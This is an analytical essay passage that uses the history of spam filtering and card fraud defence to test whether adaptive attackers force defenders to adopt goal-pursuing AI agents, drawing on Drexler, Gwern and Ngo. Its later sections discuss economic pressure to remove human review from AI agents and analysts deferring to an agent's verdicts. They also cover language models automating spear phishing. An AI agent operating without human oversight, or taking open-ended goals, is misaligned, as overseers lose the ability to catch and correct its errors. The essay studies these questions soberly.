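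The rules require bulk senders to use all three standards, but Suped's *What are the recent changes to Google's bulk sender guidelines?* notes that the weakest DMARC setting is enough. With that setting, the domain's owner doesn't ask providers to act against forgeries.

*Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, published by Valimail, which sells authentication services, reports Google's figures for the new rules. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. These figures measure unauthenticated mail rather than spam. The count falls when an honest shop adds a signature to its newsletter, even though its customers receive the same messages.

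Even if all 265 billion messages had been spam, the effect would have been modest. Over a full year, that is about 0.7 billion messages a day, or 5% of the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages that Gmail was already blocking daily. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the 15 billion figure four months before the bulk-sender rules began, along with Google's claim to stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. The 2024 rules can't have produced a catch rate that Google was already claiming in 2023, though earlier authentication may have contributed to it.

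### How long botnet shutdowns lasted

McColo hosted the machines that controlled three of the most prolific spam botnets, Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock, according to SC Media's *Spam levels remain down following McColo shutdown*. When carriers disconnected it on 11 November 2008, the infected computers stopped receiving commands but remained infected. McColo reconnected for a few hours through another carrier, Telia. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, reported that the bots began sending spam again.

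Estimates of the drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts and thought the low estimates probably came from providers that counted spam only after their blocklists had rejected much of it.

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined the shutdown's effect at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, blocklists and other simple checks removed 32% to 56% of spam before it reached the content filter. Afterwards they removed a steadier 43% or so. The provider had rejected 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses on some days before the shutdown, but only about 50,000 a day afterwards. The number of messages stopped by blocklists also fell by a larger percentage than total spam.

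Even without the shutdown, simple checks would therefore have caught much of the spam that disappeared. A 60% drop in spam sent doesn't imply an equal drop in spam delivered, and Clayton concluded that content filters became relatively more important after the shutdown.

Spam began to increase again within two weeks of the McColo shutdown and took four months to return to its old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). eWeek reported that Google dated the full recovery to the second half of March 2009, while the security company MessageLabs dated it to February. In *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009) also found that spam returned to its earlier volume, although 87% of the regions that sent it had seen some reduction.

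Rustock survived the loss of McColo and operated until March 2011, when law enforcement seized its control servers. Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, estimated the effects of this seizure and 11 other interventions between 2008 and 2013. Their data came from a spam trap that had received more than 127 billion messages in ten years. For each internet provider, they divided the number of addresses sending spam by the number of customers, then used a statistical model to separate the effect of each intervention from the usual large swings in this ratio.

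Six of the 12 takedowns reduced this measure in the first week, but only three showed a reduction after six weeks. One of those three was the Rustock takedown, which showed a fall of 20.2% in the first week and 13.9% after six. Another botnet, Coreflood, went down four weeks after Rustock, so the model can't fully separate their effects. Six weeks after Coreflood's takedown, their estimated combined effect was a 13.8% increase.

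For McColo, the model gives a 17.4% fall in the first week and a 44.6% increase after six weeks. The increase conflicts with the other accounts, which put the recovery in February or March. Edwards and colleagues acknowledged that a single trap might reflect the activity of only a few unsophisticated gangs, so the direct reports of volume are probably a better guide to McColo. Both kinds of evidence suggest that takedowns seldom have lasting effects. Cloudmark's *Botnets* attributes this to spammers renting another botnet. Cloudmark sells filters and has an interest in saying so, but its account fits the recovery after McColo.

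### Cutting off the spammers' banks

Spammers who sell goods also need a bank that will accept card payments for them. In 2011 researchers bought products from websites advertised in spam and traced the banks involved. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) called this an important bottleneck.

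A bank is much harder for spammers to replace than a website. They could buy domain names in bulk for less than a dollar each, but the researchers found no payment company that would open a suitable account in less than five days. Storm's pharmacy campaign brought in an estimated $7,000 a day, so five days without card payments would have cost it $35,000 in revenue. A payment block also affects every sale, including those from messages that got past a filter.

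DnB Nord, the parent of a Latvian bank that had allegedly handled such payments, acted quickly and confirmed that it had stopped working with the customer. Other spammers continued for a while. The researchers placed more orders over the next four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but almost always to another in the same small group.

Visa then tightened its requirements for merchants. Edwards and colleagues report that spammers were complaining seven months after the announcement that they couldn't keep reliable card processing, and that Symantec recorded a significant drop in pharmaceutical spam. Using their model, the researchers found a change in the pattern of spam in June 2012, followed by a further decline. That timing supports the payment explanation, but Spamhaus's data show a brief rise after mid-2012 where the researchers' data show a fall, and the researchers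 warned that their model can't determine causes.

In the model, an earlier change occurs in December 2010, three months before the seizure of Rustock's servers, so the seizure can't have started the decline. Edwards and colleagues suggested that better real-time filtering may have started it by forcing spammers to adopt more expensive methods, such as hacking large numbers of email accounts. The link is uncertain because Google had introduced such filtering by 2006, years before the decline. But if Edwards and colleagues are right, filters reduced the amount of spam sent as well as the share that got through, and so caused some of the fall in spam's share of email.

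Pressure on payments affects fewer kinds of spam than filtering does. Virus Bulletin pointed out that much spam doesn't sell anything directly. A criminal who wants to steal a password or get a forged invoice paid by bank transfer doesn't need a merchant account, so tighter card rules would hardly affect him.

### What identity checks did for European payments

For many electronic payments, European rules on strong customer authentication require payers to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. For an online payment, the resulting code works only for one amount and one recipient, so a thief who steals it can't use it to buy something else.

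Within the European Economic Area, card payments made without the authentication check had twice the fraud rate of authenticated payments in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. When the merchant's payment company was outside the area, the rate without the check was three times as high by value.

Comparing fraud rates with and without authentication can mislead, as bank transfers show. Their fraud rate was higher with authentication because banks tend to require it for larger or riskier transfers and often exempt safe ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts. Suppose one group of transfers would lose 10 basis points to fraud without authentication, and authentication stops 80% of that fraud. The group still loses 2 basis points, four times the rate of a safer group that loses 0.5 basis points without authentication.

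The same problem affects cards, and the bias could go in either direction. Issuers often skip the check for small contactless payments, which have little fraud, and this makes the check look less effective than it is. But the EBA and ECB raise the possibility that thieves also choose payments that are likely to be exempt, in which case the check would have moved some fraud to unchecked payments instead of preventing it.

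Fraud rates are much higher at merchants outside the area, but the missing check can't account for the whole gap, because rates are also generally higher on cross-border payments inside the area, where the rules apply.

Fraud models help decide which payments need authentication. A payment company with a low fraud rate may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to €500 if its analysis rates the payment as low-risk. In the second half of 2024, this was the most common exemption for remote card payments, covering 31% of those made without authentication, up from 26% in early 2022. Over the same period, the fraud rate on these payments fell from about 10 basis points to 8.

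Eight basis points is close to the average for all remote card payments, although the models had selected these payments as safe. The figures don't show how much fraud the same payments would have had with authentication. An issuer could measure this by requiring authentication for a random half of the payments its model clears and comparing fraud rates between the two halves. The official series can't provide a before-and-after comparison, because its full coverage of countries begins in 2022, after the rules took effect.

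### Who pays when fraud succeeds

Liability rules act indirectly, by changing how much a bank saves when it blocks a payment. In Europe, a payment company that uses an exemption to skip authentication becomes liable for any unauthorised payment that results, so it has a reason to exempt only payments that its model rates as low-risk.

Payment companies bore more than 80% of card fraud losses in Ireland in 2024, while customers bore more than 70% in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania. Comparing fraud rates between these countries wouldn't isolate the effect of liability, because they also differ in payment habits and reporting practices, and some have very few fraud cases.

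Authentication can shift losses to customers. If a fraudster persuades a customer to approve a transfer, the customer's bank may treat the completed identity check as proof of authorisation and refuse a refund. The EBA and ECB suggest this as one possible reason why customers bore more than 80% of transfer losses in most countries. A bank's losses can therefore fall while its customers lose as much as before.

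In Britain, the effects of liability and of classifiers are hard to separate. Some banks built new models in response to the refund rule for scams, so it would be a mistake to credit either the rule or the models with the whole estimated fall in scams over Faster Payments. The rule gave banks a reason to build the models, which helped them stop payments they would otherwise have had to refund.

### What remains for the classifier

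For email, the table roughly compares the effect of the fall in spam sent with the effect of better filters. It combines Bitdefender's miss rates in the Virus Bulletin tests of July 2009 and June 2026 with spam's share of email in 2007 and 2025. Each entry is the number of spam messages that would reach the inbox for every 10,000 legitimate ones.

| | Miss rate of 2009 | Miss rate of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
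| Spam level of 2007 | 708 | 7 |
| Spam level of 2025 | 145 | 1.5 |

The lower spam level reduces missed spam about fivefold, and the better filter reduces it almost a hundredfold. These tests make filters look better than they are, but even if they overstated the improvement tenfold, better filtering would still have reduced missed spam more than the fall in volume did. The calculation doesn't show that models that learn from messages produced the whole gain, because commercial filters also use blocklists and authentication. But simple checks of the kind Clayton studied can't explain the gain alone. If they removed half of the spam, the remaining stages would have to miss fewer than 4 in 10,000 of the messages they received to achieve the 2026 result.

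Card payments leave less room for the classifier. Authenticated payments made up about 64% of the value of electronic card payments in Europe in 2024. If the payments without authentication had twice the fraud rate of the others, removing the check would raise the average rate from

0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 2 = 1.36

to 2, an increase of 47%. Applied to the ECB's 2021 loss rate, that would mean 4.1 basis points instead of 2.8, not far below the 4.8 of 2008. The calculation uses a ratio from 2024 for an earlier year and ignores the problem of selection, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that identity checks could account for more than half of the fall since 2008, with chips responsible for some of the rest. Fraud models may still have prevented an increase as people moved their shopping online, where fraud is more common.

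A defence can win the contest by keeping harm down indefinitely, or it can keep losses bearable until new rules or technology take away the fraudsters' method. Commercial filters come close to the first outcome for bulk spam, if their blocklists and authentication checks are counted along with their learned models. Spam returned within months of the McColo shutdown, and filters had to deal with it again. Spam that sold goods also fits the second case, because filters limited how much of it people saw while card networks made it harder for spammers to collect the money.

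The second description fits card fraud better. Fraud models screened payments for years before chips made copied cards much less useful, and they now work alongside identity checks online. American debit card losses rose even though large American issuers had used these models since the 1990s, which is a reason not to expect more from the models alone. Neither description fits authorised payment scams in the years before Britain's refund rule, because many banks had too little reason to build models that could recognise these scams.

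## Who pursues the goal: engineers, automation and newly added agents

A classifier only returns scores, so it can't keep up with adversaries by itself. A person or another system has to notice a new attack, explain how it works, choose a response, build it, release it and judge the result. A goal-pursuing system would do all six jobs. At companies that have described their anti-abuse work, people and software share these jobs, and software has gradually taken on more of them.

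### From Brightmail's technicians to Facebook's policies

Brightmail, a San Francisco company founded in 1998, filtered spam for internet providers. Kane's *Managing Email with Brightmail* (2002) described its operations centre from the viewpoint of a regional provider that had just become a customer. Software there tracked how many copies of each message reached Brightmail's decoy addresses, and how often. Technicians read the messages and wrote rules to catch similar ones. The company then sent the new rules to its customers. By the release of version 5.0, it generally did so every five to ten minutes (ServerWatch, *Brightmail Steps Up Fight Against Spam With Version 5.0 Release*). Brightmail dropped a rule when spammers stopped sending the messages it caught.

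Kane's company had previously left this work to one mail administrator, who was losing because most spam arrived while he was off duty. Brightmail's technicians did much the same job, but around the clock and for many providers at once. A rule they wrote after seeing one provider's spam protected all the others.

Symantec bought Brightmail in 2004. An undated Symantec installation manual describes automatic tools that evaluate mail and issue filters, while technicians monitor the tools and help confirm what is spam. In Sun Microsystems' *Sun Java System Messaging Server 6 2005Q4 Administration Guide*, technicians still write the rules, so it isn't clear when automatic tools took over this work.

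Automation sometimes required more people to take part. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman recalled that 20 people labelled the mail for Microsoft's early spam filter, which then went many months without an update. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message each, and software could learn a new filter from over a million messages in about an hour.

By March 2011 Facebook's defence system was checking 25 billion user actions a day, too many for people to approve individually. SBS reported that about 30 people oversaw the system and that it could act without consulting them. But people had chosen its responses in advance, as *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) explains.

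Programs searched the activity logs for anomalies and fed new examples to the models, sometimes every second. Analysts wrote policies that linked classifier scores to responses. One example policy moved a message to the spam folder if it contained a link, a fake-account classifier's score was above 0.41 and a bad-link classifier's score was above 0.74. Other policies could block an action, require proof of identity or disable an account.

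Engineers also had to invent features. At first, adding one meant changing the code and installing it on thousands of machines. They later created a small programming language that let them add features while the system was running. This made their work faster, but they still chose the features themselves.

Stein and his co-authors thought speed could matter more than accuracy. They would rather use a filter with a 2% false positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. They also tried to slow the attacker down. Facebook could hide a suspected phisher's messages from everyone except the phisher, who would take longer to realise he needed a new method.

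Facebook's *My first year fighting spam* (2012), by an engineer on the response team, gives an example of work that software couldn't do. Facebook had learned to catch many fake accounts before they sent any friend requests. A website advertising Russian brides got round this by having its fake accounts comment on public discussions and wait for real users to send them requests. An engineer had to understand the trick before adjusting the system to block it. Attackers sometimes responded to a new defence within hours and usually began their attacks on a Friday night, so the team stayed on call and used automatic monitoring.

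The table shows who did each job at the two companies.

| Job | Brightmail, 2002 | Facebook, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Software counted messages, technicians read them | Mostly software, using anomalies and user reports |
| Explain it | Technicians | Engineers |
| Choose the response | Technicians | Analysts, through policies |
| Build it | Technicians wrote rules | Software trained models, engineers wrote features |
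| Release it | Brightmail sent frequent updates | Designers approved models after a trial, software loaded them |
| Judge the result | Brightmail tracked which rules still caught mail | Analysts compared users with a group that the policy left alone |

Facebook reported that spam had fallen to less than 4% of messages and affected fewer than 0.5% of users, according to The Next Web's *Facebook's cyber security system checks 650,000 actions every second*.

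### What Stripe's engineers still do

Stripe's *How we built it*, by the engineer Ryan Drapeau (about 2023), describes a similar division of labour in payments. The fraud team studied past attacks for signs that a model could use, such as a pattern in throwaway email addresses, and met weekly to discuss new kinds of fraud, including those that staff had found on the dark web. Engineers then ranked their ideas for new features and tested each one.

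In one test, Stripe's engineers gave the model a signal showing whether a merchant was currently under a coordinated attack. This helped less than they expected, because the model had already learned the pattern from other data. Automation had taken over a small part of the work of explaining attacks, though nobody had planned this. Stripe also cut model training time by more than 85%, to under two hours, so engineers could test an idea several times in one working day.

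Stripe has since replaced separate models, each tuned to a known trick, with the large payments model it announced in 2025, according to WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman*. That leaves engineers less to specify by hand. But the company also employs investigators who watch criminals' chat groups for stolen card details, according to McMurray's *Why employees of fintech Stripe "lurk in the internet's sketchier chat groups"*, which cites Stripe's 2025 annual letter. People also decide which problems the software should cover. In 2026 Stripe extended its fraud product to cover customers who abuse a service by opening several accounts, according to Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*.

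### When automation becomes goal pursuit

Automatic retraining changes the classifier without an engineer's involvement, but it doesn't make the whole operation a goal-pursuing system, because the program takes the same steps every time. Stripe's fraud product, for example, has trained and evaluated new models daily since its second version, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. If fraud rises, a program of this kind can adjust the model's weights, but it can't buy new data, phone customers or relax the test that a new model has to pass. If engineers told it to reduce fraud and let it choose among such actions, it would become a goal-pursuing system.

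A rule that chooses which payments to investigate in order to learn from them is a closer case. Suppose a bank has time for one more phone call. One payment has a 95% probability of being fraudulent and another has a 50% probability. Calling about the first is more likely to stop a thief, but calling about the second teaches the model more because the answer is harder to predict. A simple rule measures this uncertainty as

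p × (1 − p),

which is 0.0475 for the first payment and 0.25 for the second. If the bank moves ten of its 100 daily calls from payments like the first to payments like the second, it finds 4.5 fewer frauds that day on average, in return for more useful labels.

The rule resembles planning because it gives up something today for a benefit later, but it only ranks payments by a fixed formula, and people decide how many calls to devote to it. A program that planned a month of checks, delays and approvals to minimise total fraud would be pursuing a goal, even with only three kinds of action to choose from.

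A language-model agent that investigates alerts also chooses its own steps, so it might examine a link in one email and look up the sender's history for another. If its task ends when it returns a verdict on one alert, it is still an AI service, of the kind Drexler described as a stable agent with a bounded task. It does some of the explaining that technicians did at Brightmail, but only one message at a time, and it doesn't decide how the company should respond to a new kind of attack. An agent that could also change the company's defences and kept going until attacks fell would be a goal-pursuing system. Whether an agent is a goal-pursuing system therefore depends more on its permissions than on its use of a language model.

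### Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft introduced its Phishing Triage Agent in March 2025 and made it generally available later that year. It handles emails that employees have reported as suspicious. According to Microsoft's documentation, each report starts the agent, which examines the evidence and records a verdict with its reasons. It closes alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves those it judges to be real threats open for an analyst to investigate and act on.

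For this work, the agent needs permission to read email and manage alerts. Microsoft advises customers to give it only the permissions it needs and to make sure that the people monitoring it have at least as much access as it does. An analyst can correct the agent and teach it a lesson for similar emails. The analyst must preview the lesson before saving it, and an administrator can reject the feedback. The agent does not, however, need anyone's approval to decide that an email is safe. Microsoft has begun to extend the agent to alerts about cloud systems and user accounts.

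In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured how the agent affected analysts' work. Bono works for Microsoft, so the trial isn't independent. In it, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails from a collection of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Some worked without the agent. Others saw its verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the top. The rest got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had arranged them. The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono simulated mistakes by giving some emails a false verdict and a plausible explanation for it.

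If analysts checked only the emails the agent flagged, they found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the group without the agent. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the other emails. When Bono assumed a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious mail, the gain fell to about threefold.

When the agent was artificially made to call a malicious email safe, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Bono concluded that there was little benefit in having people recheck emails the agent considered safe, but if nobody rechecks them, all of these mistakes go unnoticed. A company could therefore have analysts check a random sample of closed alerts without showing them the agent's verdict.

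Such mistakes may be fairly common. Bono chose the numbers of artificial mistakes to imitate an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, which was close to Microsoft's internal measurements. About 12% of the reported emails in the trial were malicious. At those rates, 1,000 reports would contain about 120 malicious emails, and the agent would close about 24 as false alarms.

Payment companies are adding similar tools, such as the one covered in Nilson Report's *Mousecat's AI fraud investigator* (2026). PayPal uses AI models in a more limited way. According to American Banker's *PayPal and Visa embrace AI for payment crime fighting*, it automatically declines the riskiest payments, but for others it shows the customer a warning suited to the level of risk and lets the customer decide. The warning system is a classifier with a narrow task and a fixed response, even if its models update often.

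### Phishing written by machines

Attackers can use language models to write spear phishing emails, which are tailored to particular people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment with 101 participants. An automated tool searched for public information about each target and used it to write a personalized email. The tool found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases.

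| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam emails from online databases | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI without help | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

If each participant received one email and the groups were about equal in size, a single click would change a group's rate by about four percentage points, so the difference between 54% and 56% isn't meaningful. Click rates differed much more between ordinary scams and emails written for a particular person. AI didn't make the personalized emails more persuasive than an expert could, but it meant that an expert was no longer needed to write them. The click rates also don't show whether the emails would have got past a filter.

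*Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey, describes a 2024 study of phishing emails that appear to come from inside the victim's organisation. In the study, emails written by a language model worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

Criminals may not yet use these methods much. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares machine-written emails with real phishing that people had reported since September 2023. Language models labelled the emails, and their labels matched those of human coders 99% of the time in a check of 200 emails. They found personal details in 75% to 92% of the machine-written emails, depending on the method, but in only 8.6% of the real spear-phishing emails. However, reported phishing may include too few personalised attacks, because a convincing email to one person is less likely to be reported than a crude one sent to thousands. The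 real emails may also include some that criminals wrote with AI.

For the same reason, it is hard to measure how much spam language models now write. A message doesn't record its author, so researchers have to use a detector and correct for its mistakes. Suppose a detector recognises 70% of machine-written messages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 31% of spam, the true share is

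(31 − 5) ÷ (70 − 5) = 40%.

The correction will be wrong if spammers switch to a model that the detector recognises less often. Even an accurate estimate of the share of spam made with AI wouldn't measure harm, since a spammer may use AI only to correct spelling.

A speaker in American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* says that agents can now create false identities, upload forged documents and learn from failed attempts without human help. The claim describes what agents can do but doesn't show how many criminals use them this way. Documenting a case would require evidence, such as the agent's logs, of which steps the agent chose and which its operator chose.

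Attackers who adapt faster could do serious damage even if each attack worked no better than before. In the earlier example, thieves found a new method every 60 days, and a bank that responded in three days lost an average of $900 a day. If agents helped the thieves find a new method every six days, the same bank would be exposed half the time and would lose $9,000 a day. To bring its losses back to $900 a day, it would have to respond in about seven hours.

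### When the customer is an AI agent

Honest customers have started using AI agents too, which can make their purchases harder for fraud models to distinguish from theft. Suppose the shoe buyer asks an agent to find her a pair of boots, and it places orders with three shops within a minute. In a model's velocity features, those orders look like a thief testing her card, and a thief's agent could behave in exactly the same way.

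Stripe offers a payment token that lets an agent use a buyer's saved card without seeing its details. According to Stripe's *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026*, the token also passes information about risk to the fraud model. Stripe has claimed that fraud rates were "near zero" in early use by several retailers but gave no baseline, according to notes on sysdesign-wiki. Rates may have been low because the first customers to use the service were unusually honest, or because thieves had not tried it yet.

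Labeling disputed payments will also be difficult. If a customer's AI agent buys the wrong boots and the customer disputes the payment, no fraud has occurred. Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services, warned of such cases in The Green Sheet's *'I didn't buy that, my AI did' trend emerges, warns Chargebacks911* (2026). A bank that labels all such disputes as fraud would train its model to refuse payments from honest customers' agents.

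### Whether the figures have moved

The best commercial filters did well in Virus Bulletin's June 2026 test, years after language models became widely available. But the test relies mainly on spam traps, so it could miss an increase in successful spear phishing.

British payment losses from scams rose in the first half of 2026, while those from unauthorised fraud fell slightly. This could be because AI helps swindlers more than thieves, but the totals don't separate scams that used AI from the rest.

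Stripe's figures are more favourable to defenders. Its *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* reports that dispute rates for its merchants fell by an average of 17% over three years, and its annual letter claims that attempts to test stolen cards fell by almost 80% in two years. But Stripe sells fraud protection, and thieves who stopped testing cards at its merchants may have moved elsewhere. Stripe also says that more than 60% of businesses saw a rise in 2025 in first-party fraud, in which customers abuse refunds or free trials. Its *How AI changes the fight against fraud* blames AI for making this easier. The 60% figure is a share of businesses and doesn't show how much they lost.

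It is too early to see how defenders' agents have affected losses. Microsoft's agent has been generally available for less than a year, and full-year loss figures for 2026 won't appear until 2027. Even then, researchers couldn't isolate the agents' effect from a national total unless it separated companies that use them from those that don't.

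## The argument from the record, premise by premise

Three writers have argued about whether bounded AI services can compete with goal-pursuing systems. They discuss AI in general rather than spam or card fraud, but their disagreement shows which facts about those two contests matter.

### Drexler, Gwern and Ngo

Drexler bases part of his case for services on pooled experience. If N copies of a system do similar work and report to one developer, the developer gathers experience N times as fast, and each copy bears 1/N of the cost of training. If the developer also corrects each new error promptly, any given copy has at most about a 1/N chance of encountering it. A spam filter that learned from a single mailbox would have none of these advantages.

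Drexler accepts that competition will hand some decisions to AI in areas where people are too slow, such as missile guidance and high-frequency trading. He thinks strategy is different because the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one. A strategy that people chose slowly can still include fast responses. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it allows for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, because giving up more of it would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

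The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects competition to favour agents for two reasons, speed and human error. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process can't save more time than that step takes. If human oversight takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the rest of the program can at most double its speed. On human error, Gwern cites chess teams that combined people with computers. At first the people chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

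His other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose their data. Suppose every payment above some unknown amount between $0 and $1,000 is fraudulent and every payment below it is genuine. Finding that amount to within about a dollar takes roughly 1,000 labels if the payments are random. It takes ten if the system always picks the payment in the middle of the remaining range, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real problems are more complicated, but Gwern cites theoretical results with gains of this kind. He adds that a model trained on routine cases has gaps that a competitive setting quickly exposes.

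Gwern concedes that laws and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agrees with Drexler about the near future, expecting services to be able to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. But he sees a dilemma after that, because powerful services are hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He argues that many tasks don't divide into separate parts. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall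 impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and he doesn't see how several services could share that work.

Ngo also expects companies to remove people to be more efficient. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice is no longer needed, and the company may then give the system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

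### The five premises

The argument from spam and card fraud runs as follows:

1. Spammers and fraudsters adapted to the defences.
2. Defenders held parity with them.
3. Scoped classifiers did much of the work.
4. No goal-pursuing AI system was involved.
5. Other contests with adaptive opponents are similar in the ways that matter.

The conclusion is that adaptive opponents do not, by themselves, force a defender to use a goal-pursuing AI system.

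The first four premises are about the history of the two contests, and none of them comes from Drexler, Gwern or Ngo. The claim of similarity is closest to Drexler's view, since he expects services to cover an ever wider range of tasks. Gwern and Ngo give reasons to doubt that claim. The argument's conclusion is weaker than Drexler's, which is that general-purpose agents offer no compelling advantage over services.

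If spammers adapted, defenders kept up and no goal-pursuing AI system was involved, then email is a counterexample to the claim that adaptive opponents always make such systems necessary. This part of the argument doesn't depend on email resembling other contests. The resemblance matters when somebody uses email to predict the outcome of another contest, such as the defence of a power grid.

### Opponents who wanted cheap profit

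There is good evidence that spammers adapted. At Hotmail, for example, they switched from a trick that filters had learned to catch to one that still worked. The strongest objection is that they adapted only while it was profitable, so defenders may have kept up only because their opponents gave up easily. Suppose a new method of fraud earns a thief $20,000 before the bank blocks it. He will be willing to spend $5,000 looking for one, but he will stop looking if the bank responds faster and cuts his earnings to $2,000. A spy who wants to read one minister's email may be willing to spend $1 million, and another person's mailbox is no use to him.

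But people who stop when they start losing money can still be adaptive, and some profit-seekers are patient and well paid. Americans report losing nearly $3 billion a year to business email fraud, in which one convincing message can be worth weeks of preparation. However, filters have the least certain record against that kind of fraud. The objection therefore doesn't refute the first premise, but it weakens the claim of similarity, because success against bulk spammers is little evidence of how filters would do against opponents who will keep trying at a loss.

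### When one miss is enough

The claim of parity is probably true for bulk spam and fits British and European card losses, but it fails for American debit cards even when only fraud losses are counted. None of the evidence fully accounts for false positives and the cost of defence.

Parity is also an average, and an average can hide a disaster. Suppose a filter catches 99.98% of malicious messages, about as many as the best commercial products catch in tests, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of n messages gets through is

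1 − 0.9998ⁿ,

which is 18% for 1,000 messages, 63% for 5,000 and 86% for 10,000. If the messages advertise pills, two misses in 10,000 is an excellent result. If any one of them could give a criminal control of a hospital's computers, the same filter will probably fail.

One reply is that the same formula would apply to an AI agent, since no defence catches everything. A hospital can also limit what one message can do, for example by preventing staff from installing software and by keeping backups offline. Both points are sound but don't fully answer the objection. Engineers improve a filter by studying the messages it missed, so the defender has to survive those misses. Drexler's calculation also assumes a developer can correct an error after somebody has encountered it. The history of spam doesn't support relying on retraining if the first serious failure ends the contest.

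### Credit for chips and identity checks

The claim that classifiers contributed much to reducing spam and fraud is stronger for email than for cards. A rough calculation suggests that identity checks could explain more than half of the fall in European card losses since 2008, and chips explain some of the rest.

Even if chips and passwords deserve most of the credit, card issuers still limited fraud without a goal-pursuing AI system. But the record would then be weaker evidence of what narrow AI can achieve, and a defender in another field might have nothing comparable to a chip.

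### Replacing the engineers

The most natural objection to the fourth premise is that the engineers were goal-pursuing agents and were part of the defence. They noticed new attacks, thought of responses and persisted for decades, and filters that nobody maintained got worse. On this view, the contest always needed an agent to pursue the goal, and the past was unusual only in that the agent was human.

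The objection is right about the history. Defenders of the argument can reply that its conclusion concerns AI systems, and that Drexler proposes leaving the goals to people. But this leaves open whether people will keep setting the goals once a machine can do so.

Suppose an email provider replaced its engineers with an AI agent that had the same access. The agent could read complaints, collect examples, train and release filters, spend the budget and write to hosting companies, while the filter would still only return scores. If the agent were exactly as good as the engineers, customers would receive the same amount of spam as before, so nobody could detect the change from the spam figures. The record therefore shows that people were good enough for the job, but not that an agent would have been worse.

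Whether a company would make the change depends partly on how much time it saves. The table gives invented figures for a bank's response to a new kind of fraud, before and after it automates most of the work.

| Step | Hours before automation | Hours after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting labels | 48 | 1 |
| Training | 2 | 1 |
| Testing | 20 | 1 |
| Decisions by people | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 72 | 5 |
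| Total without people | 70 | 3 |

Removing people shortens the response by 3% before automation and by 40% afterwards. This is Gwern's point about Amdahl's law, and it means people will look more and more like the bottleneck as the other steps speed up.

The money saved is the same in both cases, though. In the earlier example, a new method of fraud cost the bank $18,000 a day, or $750 an hour, so avoiding a two-hour delay saves $1,500. A faulty model that wrongly refused an extra 1% of payments cost $50,000 a day. If such a fault takes a day to discover, removing people saves money only if it causes fewer than three extra faults per 100 releases, because $1,500 is 3% of $50,000. If the fraud cost $7,500 an hour, the bank would break even at 30 extra faults per 100 releases. The pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest where each hour of delay is expensive and mistakes are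 cheap to reverse.

Signs of this pressure already appear in Bono's trial of Microsoft's triage agent, which found little benefit in having analysts recheck the emails the agent had judged safe. On a small scale, those analysts resemble Ngo's chief executive, who can't improve on the advice. But people still decide how the company defends itself, and Drexler would draw the line between tactics and strategy in roughly the same place.

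### No autonomous defender to compare

For most of the period, nobody could have built an autonomous defender worth using, so its absence may reflect the technology of the time more than what defenders needed. No bank has published a trial in which an AI agent ran one half of its fraud defence and engineers ran the other, so we can't conclude from the record that services do as well as agents would. Gwern's claim is about this comparison, since he expects people who use agents to outcompete those who don't.

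The reply is that a defense can be good enough without being the best. If engineers with classifiers can keep spam under control, spammers don't force a provider to adopt an agent, although a rival provider still might force it to.

The pressure a rival could exert depends on the room for improvement. Take someone who receives 40 legitimate messages a day and, at the 2025 level of spam, about 33 spam messages. A filter that misses two spam messages in 10,000 lets one through about every five months. A rival that halved the miss rate would let one through every ten months, and hardly anyone would change provider for that. Even if real miss rates are ten times as high as in the tests, the rival would only reduce missed spam from one message every two weeks to one a month. Authorised payment scams leave far more room for improvement, so competition is more likely to bring in agents there.

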